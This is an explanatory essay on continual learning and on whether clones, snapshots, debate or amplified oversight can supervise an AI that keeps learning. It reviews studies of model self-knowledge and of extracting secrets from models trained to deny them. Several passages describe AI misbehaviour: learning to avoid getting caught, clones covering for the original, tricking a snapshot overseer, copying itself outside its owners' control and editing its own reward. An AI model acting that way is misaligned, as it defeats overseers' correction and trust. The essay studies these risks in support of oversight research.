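McClelland and colleagues used these results to explain why the brain seems to have two memory systems, an idea called *complementary learning systems*. The *hippocampus*, a small structure deep in the brain, and nearby regions store an episode quickly, using patterns of activity that overlap little with those for other episodes. The *neocortex*, the brain's folded outer layer, changes only slightly with each experience, in connections that many memories share. In the theory, the hippocampus replays recent episodes during rest and sleep, so the neocortex learns gradually from new lessons mixed with old ones, much as the network did in the penguin experiment.

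Much of the evidence comes from brain damage. A patient known as HM could hardly form new memories after surgeons removed large parts of his hippocampal system on both sides. He also lost many memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but older ones seemed intact. In some severe cases, this loss reaches back 15 years or more. In two experiments on rats, damage within a day of a lesson left the animals performing no better than chance, but later damage did much less harm. This suggests that the memory had moved, or at least changed form.

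Patients with this kind of damage can still learn some skills, such as tracing a figure they see only in a mirror, and they improve over several sessions. They tend to show this learning only when a later task closely resembles the practice.

The theory fits the nurse quite well. She can probably describe last week's home visits, while the visits of fifteen years ago remain mainly as small changes to connections that all her other work also uses. According to McClelland and colleagues, when someone recalls a fact in many different settings, the neocortex may keep the fact and lose all the settings. The nurse could then be right about the eastern estates but be unable to name any visit that taught her this.

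This explains why experts lose track of their reasons, but not why they would be unable to state their conclusions. General facts end up in the slow store too, and most people can say that giraffes have long necks without remembering how they found out. Some neuroscientists also criticize the theory, and a language model is not a brain, so it helps to look at what language models can state about their own training.

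### What models can say about their training

In 2024, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could state a pattern that no single training example contained. They *fine-tuned* GPT-3.5, which means they trained the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. One set gave only distances and directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". Each known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the place it was paired with, so the model couldn't identify the place from a nearby city.

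The researchers trained models on about 5,000 examples for each of five mystery cities, with labels such as City 50337 for Paris. They then asked the models to name the cities, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. The models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They also assigned 57% probability to the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

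In another task, the models saw inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, each with a meaningless name. They could write correct definitions for most of the simplest ones, such as x + 14, but struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. They were also poor at combining functions they had learned separately, beating the baseline by only 6 percentage points when they had to apply one function after another.

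A third task used biased coins. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% accuracy whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models were often wrong about the exact bias, but the researchers could identify the right coin from the probabilities given by 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4. So the models had combined evidence from more than a hundred examples, even though most of them couldn't reliably state the bias.

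When the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of training the model on them, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task they compared. This gives only limited support to Byrnes's view that weights can hold things that text in the context can't replace, because the model couldn't reason in writing about the examples, and in early tests GPT-4 did better with examples in the prompt.

*Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, applied the same idea to a model's own habits. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes the result, in which a model trained on examples of insecure code, with no description of what they had in common, could output "The code I write is insecure". It also cites work by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when those models had trained on records of that behaviour.

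This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to ask an experienced AI what it has learned, but these habits may be very simple for a network to learn. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reliably produced this kind of self-knowledge with a *rank-1* change to the weights. In a table of weights with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank-1 change sets all 16 million adjustments using only 8,000 numbers. Adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity reproduced nearly all of the effect. They also found that this self-knowledge was specific to each kind of task, so a model that can describe one habit may not be able to describe another.

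The words "Paris" and "insecure" were in the models' vocabulary before fine-tuning, so training only had to connect a new habit or a new name to an existing idea. The chick sexers' rule was also a simple contrast in familiar terms, but the nurse's sense of which sites will work might not match any named idea.

### Facts that stay apart

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that a model that has learned two related facts often can't use them together, which suggests that a network's knowledge is not one connected whole. They trained four models on facts about fictional people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, with 30 phrasings of each question. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

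The models also received worked examples of such questions about 450 other trios of two people and a city, so they had plenty of practice with the format. The results depended heavily on how a model had encountered the two facts.

| How the model met the two facts | Result on the combined question |
|---|---|
| In separate training documents, with no written reasoning | No better than chance |
| In separate training documents, with written reasoning | Mostly right |
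| Together in one training document, with no written reasoning | Better than chance |
| Together in the prompt, with no written reasoning | Better than chance |
| One invented fact from fine-tuning and one real fact the model already had, with no written reasoning | About 20% right |

The last row comes from one small model, Llama 3 8B. It recalled almost all the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so combining them perfectly would have given a score of around 65%, but it scored less than a third of that. Larger models seem to do better on such questions about the real world, though some of the answers may have been in their training data.

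A network processes its input one layer at a time, so Balesni and colleagues wondered whether the second fact was stored in an earlier layer than the first, where the model couldn't use it in time. They trained the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but it made no difference. Their best guess is that the model separately learns to produce the name "Hay" when asked about Russ and to respond to that name when asked about birthplaces. The internal pattern for producing the name may not work as a prompt for looking up the birthplace. Writing "Hay" down solves the problem because the model then reads the name as part of its input.

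This is close to what a question tree does. One worker is asked for Russ's spouse and returns "Hay", and the next worker is asked where Hay was born. For knowledge of this kind, splitting the question helps the model use what it has learned. The facts are almost too separate, whereas the argument against factored cognition assumes they are entangled.

Knowledge in weights can also depend on how the training text was worded. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences that gave a fictional celebrity's name followed by a description. One said that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. When given the description and tested on the name, the fine-tuned model almost never picked the right one. A model without this fine-tuning was right nearly every time when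 all the training sentences were in its prompt.

The researchers found an exception when they made up a system of 110 categories with nonsense names, in which dogs were "gruds" and mammals were "abmes". The facts in it supported each other, as facts about real animals do. Fine-tuning alone gave better-than-chance results on reversed statements about these categories, perhaps because other facts pointed to the same answer. Overlap between facts seems to make knowledge more flexible here, much as it did for Rumelhart's sparrow.

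They also found a partial remedy. They had a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the training texts, and added these to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set often worked better than putting the original texts in the prompt. But somebody has to guess which consequences will matter. A model trained on the nurse's visit notes might be taught that the eastern estates' patients avoid the depot, but not the many other things that follow from the same notes.

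A later paper, *Latent learning* by Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), shows how large the gap between having a fact and using it can be. The researchers trained models from scratch on 4,096 codebooks that each translated 40 symbols into other symbols. The training set contained the full codebooks and messages in code, but the messages left some entries unused. A model could recite such an entry when asked for the codebook, and could encode with it when the codebook was in the prompt. Without the codebook in the prompt, it almost never used the entry correctly.

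The comparison is with rats that, in experiments from around 1930, explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty and ignored the food and water in it. When they were hungry or thirsty later, they ran straight to the right place. Damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas impairs this ability in some studies, though not all. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that remembering an episode helps because it brings back the whole experience, including details that didn't matter at the time.

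The researchers gave their models something similar by placing a relevant training document in the prompt along with several irrelevant ones. The models then did very well on the unused codebook entries, but only if their training had included practice at using a codebook they had just read. Without that practice, they got about 6% right. The researchers had also found the relevant document for the model, which may be the hard part in real life. In simulated mazes, where the model had to reach objects it had passed but never headed for, having the right memories improved performance, but it was still far from perfect.

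This helps with hand-offs in factored cognition, because a fact that one worker states in a message may be more useful to the next worker than the same fact stored in its weights. But an interview may miss relevant things that a model has learned. A model could have learned that the street lights near the depot go off at eight and still recommend the depot, because nobody had asked about lights. The advantage of context is also clearest for single facts. In *Connecting the Dots*, where the answer depended on a pattern across many examples, training on the examples worked better than reading them in context, and the nurse's judgement probably depends on such patterns.

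### Reading out what a model doesn't volunteer

A model's internal activity sometimes contains a better answer than the one it gives. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared how accurately three models ranked possible answers to factual questions when judged by their outputs and by a score computed from their internal states. The internal score was more accurate for all three, by a relative average of 40%. The possible answers still had to be supplied, just as the police in Polanyi's example gave a witness pictures of noses to choose from.

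Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested ways to extract knowledge that a model was hiding. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they had one:

- The first gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never said it.
- The second obeyed an instruction written in a simple code and wouldn't reveal what the instruction was.
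- The third answered questions as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) and denied knowing the user's gender.

A smaller model then had to guess the secret with the help of various tools. With the best tool, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model finish it. When the model had been asked about its secret directly, this approach succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. However, random guessing would get the gender right about half the time, and the smaller model had five guesses at the instruction. Hardly anything worked for the secret word. Training had suppressed the English word so strongly that asking for it in another language worked better.

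Tools that read the models' *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text, helped less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, in which case the secret may not appear in its activations. Activations show what the network is using at that moment, while most of what it has learned stays in the weights until a question requires it. Planners who want to read what an expert AI has learned about dark streets directly from its activations would therefore need to give it a case in which dark streets matter.

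Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The trained model identified a secret word, "tree", in the same kind of guessing game. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a system that can be trained without known answers. One part describes a set of activations in words, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilt version should be wrong.

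AI agents with this tool did better than those without it at finding out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with the tool could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This is a step towards eliciting latent knowledge, since nobody has to know the right answer beforehand. But a network can sometimes rebuild the activations from a description that misleads a human reader.

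Three papers from 2026 describe problems with activation oracles in particular:

- An oracle may reconstruct the text that the other model was reading and answer from that, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out. It would then appear to read the model's knowledge while adding nothing to the transcript.
- Its answer is a plain sentence with no indication of how sure it is, which is the problem that *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to fix.
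- Further training can leave it unable to report particular concepts, a failure studied in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026).

A blind spot would be especially dangerous in a supervisor, because its reports would look normal.

### How much a network can state on request

Nobody can yet say what percentage of its knowledge a network could state. A model can usually state a single fact if the question resembles the form in which it learned the fact. It can often name a simple pattern that people already have a word for. It is much less reliable when the answer depends on several things it learned separately, unless it can write out the steps or has the original material in its context.

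These results probably overstate how well networks can explain what they have learned. The researchers had to know what the model had learned to grade its answers, so they chose lessons they could state themselves. A test closer to the nurse's case would train a model on thousands of site decisions and let untrained copies question it. It would be closer still if the decisions followed a complicated formula with hundreds of small, interacting factors. If the copies still chose much worse sites than the trained model, however many questions they asked, the knowledge they lacked would be tacit in a fairly strict sense.

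The models in all these experiments were also not lifelong learners. Researchers trained them, in most cases by adding a few thousand examples to a finished model, and then stopped. Cywiński and colleagues could therefore compare each secret-keeping model with the original and confirm that their tools were detecting what the new training had taught. An agent that had learned from ten years of work would have no such clean comparison, because each lesson would have changed weights that thousands of earlier lessons had already shaped. It would also keep changing, so a tool that interpreted its activations correctly in January might misinterpret them by June.

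## Whether copies can check a learner that keeps learning

An operator can copy a continual learner even if nobody can write down everything it knows. An AI's weights are a file that a second machine can run, whereas a hospital can't duplicate a nurse with twenty years' experience. Whether copying makes factored cognition workable depends on when the operator made the copy and what the copy has to do.

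### Outsiders, snapshots and clones

The argument against factored cognition relies on fresh workers who lack the learner's experience. A fresh worker could be any of these:

- An *outsider* has never had the learner's experience. It could be a person, or a model that somebody trained for other work.
- A *snapshot* is a copy of the learner's weights from an earlier time, without what the learner has learned since.
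- A *clone* is a copy of the learner's current weights with its working memory cleared.

Suppose an AI has run a district's health services for ten years and now has to choose a site for a clinic.

| Worker | What it knows about the district | Main weakness as a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Whatever is in the files it receives | Can't tell a good judgement from a bad one |
| Snapshot from year eight | Eight years of experience | Doesn't know what has changed since |
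| Clone | All ten years of experience | Has the same faults as the original |

A clone keeps the tacit knowledge because that knowledge is in the weights. It loses only the current context, such as which three sites the district is considering, and an ordinary hand-off can supply that.

How much a clone loses depends on how quickly experience gets into the weights. Byrnes thinks this happens very fast in the brain. He believes that if a man introduces himself as Fred and you call him Fred a minute later, connections in your brain have already changed. A reader objected that people who have taken Rohypnol, a sedative that stops them forming lasting memories, can still remember a name for a couple of minutes, which suggests that the brain has a temporary store. This surprised Byrnes a little, but he kept his view. If a brain-like AGI learned as fast as he expects, its clone would lose only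 the last few thoughts, whereas if it updated its weights overnight, a clone made in the afternoon would lose the morning's work.

### Sharing work among clones

The tacit-knowledge objection is weak against a tree made of clones. A clone in the Access worker's position would have ten years' experience of watching patients turn up or stay away, so it would probably ask how many people would come as well as how many could.

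Byrnes himself expects people to use copies in this way. He compares this to a machine that duplicates a skilled adult a thousand times and sends the copies to a thousand different jobs. Each copy would need some training for its new job, but nobody would have to raise and educate it again.

A clone still has to see enough of the problem to use what it knows. Even a thousand clones of Dai's translator couldn't use her skill if each saw only a few words at a time. The secure version of amplification, which uses tiny questions, would waste most of a clone's knowledge, so clones are more useful in a tree with large questions.

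Clones also stop being identical once they start work. If ten of them spend thirty days on different projects, they gain 300 days of experience in total, but each has only its own thirty. Their operator may not be able to combine the ten sets of weights, because different lessons change the same connections, as the penguin and robin facts did in Rumelhart's network. The operator could delete the clones after each job, which keeps the team identical but throws away what they learned. The operator could also train the original on records of all ten projects, mixed with older material to limit forgetting. Until that happens, the clones have to tell each other what they have learned, which is a smaller version of the hand-off problem.

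### Faults that copies share

Clones are much less useful for supervision. Suppose the AI makes ten bad decisions, four through carelessness and six because it has learned something false about the district. A clone that reviews the decisions may catch most of the careless ones, but it will probably approve the other six because it has learned the same false thing.

A clone would also share the original's motives. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that when people reward behaviour that looks good to them, an AI that avoids getting caught earns the same reward as one that avoids bad behaviour. He expects a powerful learner to end up trying not to get caught. A clone with the same aim might cover for the original.

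Clearing the clone's working memory helps a little, because people could then question a clone that doesn't know what the original has told them, as police question suspects in separate rooms. If the original made up a story, the two accounts might differ. But copies with the same weights are quite likely to make up the same story.

A snapshot from before the fault developed doesn't have this problem. Byrnes has considered giving a snapshot a veto over some of the later AI's decisions, and calls it a reasonable idea, maybe even a good one. He worries that the later AI might work out how to trick the snapshot. The later AI might also have changed for the better, in which case the snapshot would hold it back.

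A snapshot's usefulness as a check depends heavily on its age. Yesterday's snapshot has nearly all of the learner's knowledge and faults. A snapshot from two years ago is more likely to be free of a recent fault, but it contains nothing about how patients responded to last year's new bus route.

An operator could try to get round this with a chain of snapshots, in which each day's copy checks what changed by the next day, so that no copy has much to catch up on. But small failures add up over many steps, as they do in the induction argument for amplification. If a harmful change has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of getting past the check, the chance of a year without one is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%.

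### The price of a spot check

*Amplified oversight* means using AI systems to help supervise other AI systems. In the version Byrnes criticises, people use a trusted, weaker AI to oversee a stronger one they don't trust. The weaker AI can supposedly do everything the stronger one can, but it needs a bigger team and more time. This is feasible because the team has to check only a small sample of the stronger AI's outputs, say 0.1%.

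Byrnes doesn't believe this works for a continual learner. He imagines an AI that has spent six months working out the strategy and organisation of a start-up. Every decision it makes builds on what it has learned about that business. A supervisor that sees one decision in isolation can't tell whether it is good without redoing the whole project up to that point. Byrnes concludes that checking 0.1% of the outputs is hardly any easier than checking all of them.

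The cost of checking n outputs is:

B + cn

B is the time it takes to learn the background, and c is the time it takes to check one output after that. As an invented example, suppose the AI has been learning for six months, or about 180 days. A weaker supervisor might need three times as long to learn the same things, so B is 540 days. Suppose also that the AI has produced 1,000 outputs and each takes 0.1 day to check.

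- Checking 0.1% of the outputs, which is one output, takes 540 + 0.1 = 540.1 days.
- Checking all of them takes 540 + 100 = 640 days.

Checking a thousandth of the outputs therefore takes 84% as much work as checking all of them. If the supervisor already knew the background, it would take a thousandth as much.

The result depends on how much time the background takes compared with the rest of the work. If the AI had produced 100,000 outputs, checking them all would take 10,540 days, including 540 for the background, while checking 0.1% would take 550. Byrnes's argument is strongest for an agent that learns a lot and makes relatively few decisions, as the heads of start-ups and health districts do. The supervisor could also spread the 540 days over many clones of the AI. With a hundred clones at work, the background would take 5.4 days for each, at least until the clones diverged.

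A single output would be a poor sample anyway. If 5% of the AI's decisions are bad, a supervisor has to check 59 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. This takes 545.9 days, barely longer than checking one decision, so a supervisor who has already learned the background may as well check a lot more than 0.1%. But 540 days is three times as long as the AI spent on the work, and by then the company will have acted on most of the decisions.

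### What would make checking cheaper

The calculation assumes that the supervisor arrives at the end, learns everything alone and can judge an output only by understanding the reasons for it. Each could be false. The numbers in the table are again invented.

| How the supervisor checks | Background | One output | All 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the whole business alone | 540 days | 540.1 days | 640 days |
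| Reads good notes | 60 days | 60.1 days | 160 days |
| Questions the learner about each output | None | 2 days | 2,000 days |
| Looks at each output's effects | None | 0.1 day | 100 days |

Good notes would help most if the AI could state what it knows but hadn't done so. Naur's group B struggled even with excellent documents, so 60 days may be optimistic. The AI under inspection would also write the notes, and it could leave out whatever made it look bad.

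By asking questions, the supervisor can get only the background that a particular decision needs, much as Bob did by speaking first in the INDEX problem. With these numbers, questioning is more efficient for up to 284 outputs, and beyond that it is better to learn the whole business. But the supervisor has to think of the right questions, and the learner has to answer honestly. Research on eliciting latent knowledge tries to secure honest answers.

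Judging outputs by their effects takes the least understanding. People can see whether patients come to the clinic without knowing why the AI expected them to. But the effects may take years to appear, and some are irreversible. Byrnes gives the examples of an AI that copies itself to computers outside its owners' control and one that edits its own reward function.

A supervisor could also learn alongside the AI from the first day. This may not save much work, but the supervisor would be ready whenever a decision was due. Following someone's discoveries is usually quicker than making them, because the supervisor can be told which ideas failed without having to try them. But if the supervisor learns at a third of the AI's speed, following a discovery has to take at most a third of the work of making it, or the supervisor will fall further behind every day.

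A supervisor may be able to combine these methods. The Glasgow physicists Collins studied came to trust their Russian visitor through his small, correct predictions. A supervisor could similarly ask the AI for many small predictions about next week, keep score, and use the record to decide how far to trust its larger plans. This would show whether the AI understands the business, but an AI with bad motives could also make excellent predictions.

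### A supervisor that changes as it learns

Byrnes sees another problem if the supervisor does learn the background. He expects a continual learner's motives to shift as it thinks of new options and sees the world in new terms. A supervisor must learn to think in the same terms to judge those options, so its own motives may shift too. Byrnes says he would gradually stop trusting even a supervisor he had trusted at the start.

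This seems too strong as a general rule. Most auditors learn how fraud works without committing it. The supervisor would also have a different job and different rewards from the AI it was watching, so the same ideas needn't push its motives the same way. But a weaker version of the claim is hard to dispute. People who tested the supervisor in January can't assume the results still hold in June. They could replace it every few months with a fresh copy, but each replacement would have to learn the background again.

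Byrnes also doubts that there will be a trustworthy supervisor. In mid-2025, he thought that language models were basically fine but not competent enough to make a large difference, and that nobody knew how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy. Language models have become much more competent since then, which weakens his claim that they aren't competent enough.

In March 2026, Byrnes wrote in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) that he has always doubted that amplification's algorithms would work very well, and that he doesn't expect the resulting AIs to be powerful enough to matter much. He discusses an AI that contains a learned model of its human supervisor and drops any plan the supervisor would dislike. One of the AI's plans might involve "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up. The model of the supervisor can't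 judge this plan, because the supervisor doesn't know what the phrase means.

A reader replied that the AI must have built the concept out of others that are closer to what people already understand, so developers could reward the AI for explaining the plan until the modelled supervisor understood it. If the concept is nonsense, the supervisor should reject the plan. This is a fair answer for ideas that take an hour to explain, but if an idea takes months to explain, the supervisor would have to spend those months learning it.

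Byrnes wants to save one part of Christiano's programme. He describes a man called Alex who greatly admires an honest man called Hugh and would love his approval. Alex doesn't try to win it by deceiving Hugh, because he can imagine what Hugh would think of the plan. Byrnes hopes that something similar could work in a brain-like AGI. The imagined judge wouldn't need to be given background, since it is part of the learner and can draw on everything the learner knows. But Byrnes has no plan for building it yet, and another reader asked what would correct the AI if the approval it imagined drifted from what is good.

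### Copies that argue with each other

Google DeepMind's safety researchers are more hopeful about amplified oversight. They describe, for example, a form of debate in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's outputs and a human judge penalises the copy that made the mistake.

Both copies could be clones of a continual learner. Each would have the knowledge to spot errors in the other's decision, and its training would give it an incentive to point them out. This is a good answer to the worry that clones share each other's faults, because a clone that isn't honest by nature can still point out errors if it is trying to win.

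A critic complained that the scheme assumes developers can already give a model the goal of seeking the truth. A defender replied that they only need to set up a game in which honesty wins, and that there are theorems about such games. The defender conceded that the theorems often show that honesty is a winning strategy but not that it is the only one. The theorems also assume that the models are capable enough, and training may not find the strategy that the theory predicts.

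The critic also asked how debate could apply to an agent that acts continuously and never hands over a finished plan. The defender replied that the agent doesn't have to stop, because the copies can argue about its actions afterwards. That makes debate more a way to audit actions than to prevent harm, at least once the AI is in use.

However, the judge is still an outsider. If one clone points out that the street lights near the depot go off at eight, the judge can check that. But if the clones disagree about whether patients from the eastern estates will use the depot, and both are relying on ten years of small cues, neither has much evidence to show the judge. Ought's judges had a similar problem with the scattered evidence in film reviews. Training the clones to debate would also change their weights, and developers would have to repeat the training as the original went on learning.

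The judge could be an earlier generation of AI that people already trust. For a continual learner, this would be an earlier snapshot of itself. The critic expected each generation to be no better aligned than its predecessor, and probably worse. The defender thought alignment could improve or decline, since a stronger model is better at finding situations in which it would misbehave, and developers can use those situations to train its successor.

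### How much carries over from today's AI

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that future AI will need entirely new safety methods. Commenting on *Foom & Doom 2*, he expected many or most of the techniques he thinks about to work both for language models and for agents like MuZero. He named learning from human feedback, interpretability and *control*, which means limiting the harm an AI could do even if it were trying to. He agreed that the two kinds of AI can be very different from an alignment perspective.

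Greenblatt also expects any change to be gradual. If developers move towards agents like MuZero, he thinks they will probably use language models as components, and they will have worse versions of the new AI before a full AGI. Another reader similarly said that developers could add the dangerous abilities one at a time and test their safety methods at each stage, though the last step would still be frightening.

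None of this lowers the 540 days it takes to learn the background. But some control methods don't require a supervisor to know the background. For example, a company can block an AI from sending its weights to outside computers without anyone understanding the AI's business strategy. The block only works if the AI doesn't find a way round it, which becomes harder to rely on as the AI gets cleverer. Gradual change would also give researchers a chance to measure how long the background takes to learn, using weaker learners, before it mattered.

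### Whether imitation can copy a learner

Some versions of amplification train a model to imitate people, so an imitation of a careful human might be able to supervise a continual learner. However, Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that such an imitation would be stuck at one stage of the person's life.

Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns the Atari game *Breakout* by trial and error over a million steps. Developers train a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the program's moves. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. The original program would keep improving over the next ten million moves, but he thinks the transformer wouldn't. The program improves by changing its weights, and the transformer would have to reproduce millions of these changes using only its activations.

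Byrnes applies the same reasoning to a person he calls Joe. A language model can imitate Joe today or Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. But Byrnes doesn't think it can imitate the way Joe learns well enough to predict what Joe would do after spending years on a completely new field.

A reader offered a counterexample, an agent that had trained on another agent's learning history and seemed to improve faster than its teacher. Byrnes compared this to watching a friend take an hour and twenty tries to beat the boss in a video game, then beating it yourself in two tries. The person watching has learned how to beat the boss, which is different from learning how to learn. The reader admitted misreading the graph but did not concede that Byrnes's explanation covered every result in the paper. Byrnes suggested a cleaner test in which the training data stops while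 the teacher is still improving, to see whether the student goes on to do better than anything it has seen.

Another reader tried something similar, training a small network to imitate a standard strategy for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The network trained on runs of 50 steps and continued to learn up to step 100. This problem is much easier than *Breakout*, but the result shows that imitation can teach a network to do some learning beyond the length of its training runs.

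In a separate exchange, a critic argued that a system could keep changing its weights as it worked, while developers used imitation to adjust *how* it learned until it learned as a person does. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle if the developers already had a family of learning algorithms that included something like the human one. He asked why they wouldn't then run a million copies of Joe at a hundred times human speed. The critic replied that it might be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years, since nobody has lived that long and it isn't clear what a faithful imitation would do.

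This dispute matters for human-like supervisors but not for clones, because an operator who has a learner's weights and program can copy both without imitation. If Byrnes is right, an imitation of a careful human captures that person at one point in time and will fall behind a learner that never stops learning. A supervisor that could keep up would also need to be a continual learner, which would raise the question of whether it could be trusted.

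### How much AI systems learn after release

Leading AI models in January 2026 did not learn in this way. That month, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained that a frontier model's weights stay frozen after its release. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is reading notes from a separate database. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* also notes that most current AI systems don't have continual learning built in.

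Today's agents are easier to supervise than Byrnes's start-up founder because a second copy can read the notes and transcripts from an agent's six months at a company. Learning the background mostly takes reading time, although the record may be too long to read at once.

Companies can add to a released model. The most popular method, *low-rank adaptation*, puts a small set of new weights on top of the frozen ones. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but wouldn't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

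Google has tried more ambitious designs. Its Titans architecture, from December 2024, runs a small memory module beside a frozen core model, and the module updates its own weights when it gets surprising input. Nested Learning, from November 2025, has fast layers that update immediately and slow layers that stay stable to prevent forgetting. HOPE, a model that uses it, did better than standard transformers on several benchmarks. But HOPE had at most 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and the tests didn't measure whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, doubted that the work was enough to solve continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, thought it probably just made the model forget a little less.

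Designs like Titans could help with supervision. If a system keeps everything it learns on the job in a separate module, developers can remove it and compare how the system behaves with and without it. They could also give the module to a supervisor. This would be much harder with a brain-like AGI, because new lessons would change the same weights as old ones.

Narrower systems are further along. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. The models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the old ones, and the machines produce too much sensor data for Bosch to keep it all and retrain from scratch. Continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with other methods, including ordinary fine-tuning. Automation World's *Deep Learning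 Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a commercial example, a new feature from MVTec that lets image-recognition software adapt to changes on a production line.

These systems learn continually, but they don't pose Byrnes's problem. A maintenance model predicts whether a machine needs attention. Engineers can judge the model by comparing its predictions with what happens to the machine, without first having to understand six months of strategy.

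The problem would arise for language models if developers gave them the same ability. Byrnes says in *Foom & Doom 2* that a language model capable of AGI would probably need open-ended continual learning, which would raise his worries about supervision. He doesn't seem to think language models have reached that point, judging by the title of a July 2026 essay of his, *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*.

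Safety methods would have to change too. In her 2025 talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, updated in February 2026, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan argues that many techniques for testing and aligning AI assume a single base model that doesn't change. Developers usually train a model to behave well before release and run safety tests on the same weights the public will use. If the weights keep changing, later learning may overwrite the good behaviour. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" for models that learn after release.

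Chan looks for solutions in research on catastrophic forgetting and in the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a connected web, where a change to one belief can force changes to others. If Quine is right, retesting the AI only on what it just learned wouldn't be enough. An AI that learned a new way to cut a clinic's costs might also change how it treats patients whose care is expensive.

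Amplification makes a similar assumption, since its safety argument compares one fixed model, A(n), with the next. Developers could make the assumption hold by letting an AI learn in batches and pausing to test each new version. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that a line of released models already works roughly like this, because each version learns from what happened when people used the last one. The versions are months apart, so a tree of workers has time to examine each one. If an AI updated its weights every night, the workers would have only a few hours. Byrnes also worries that companies that keep pausing their AI for inspection will lose out to more careless rivals.
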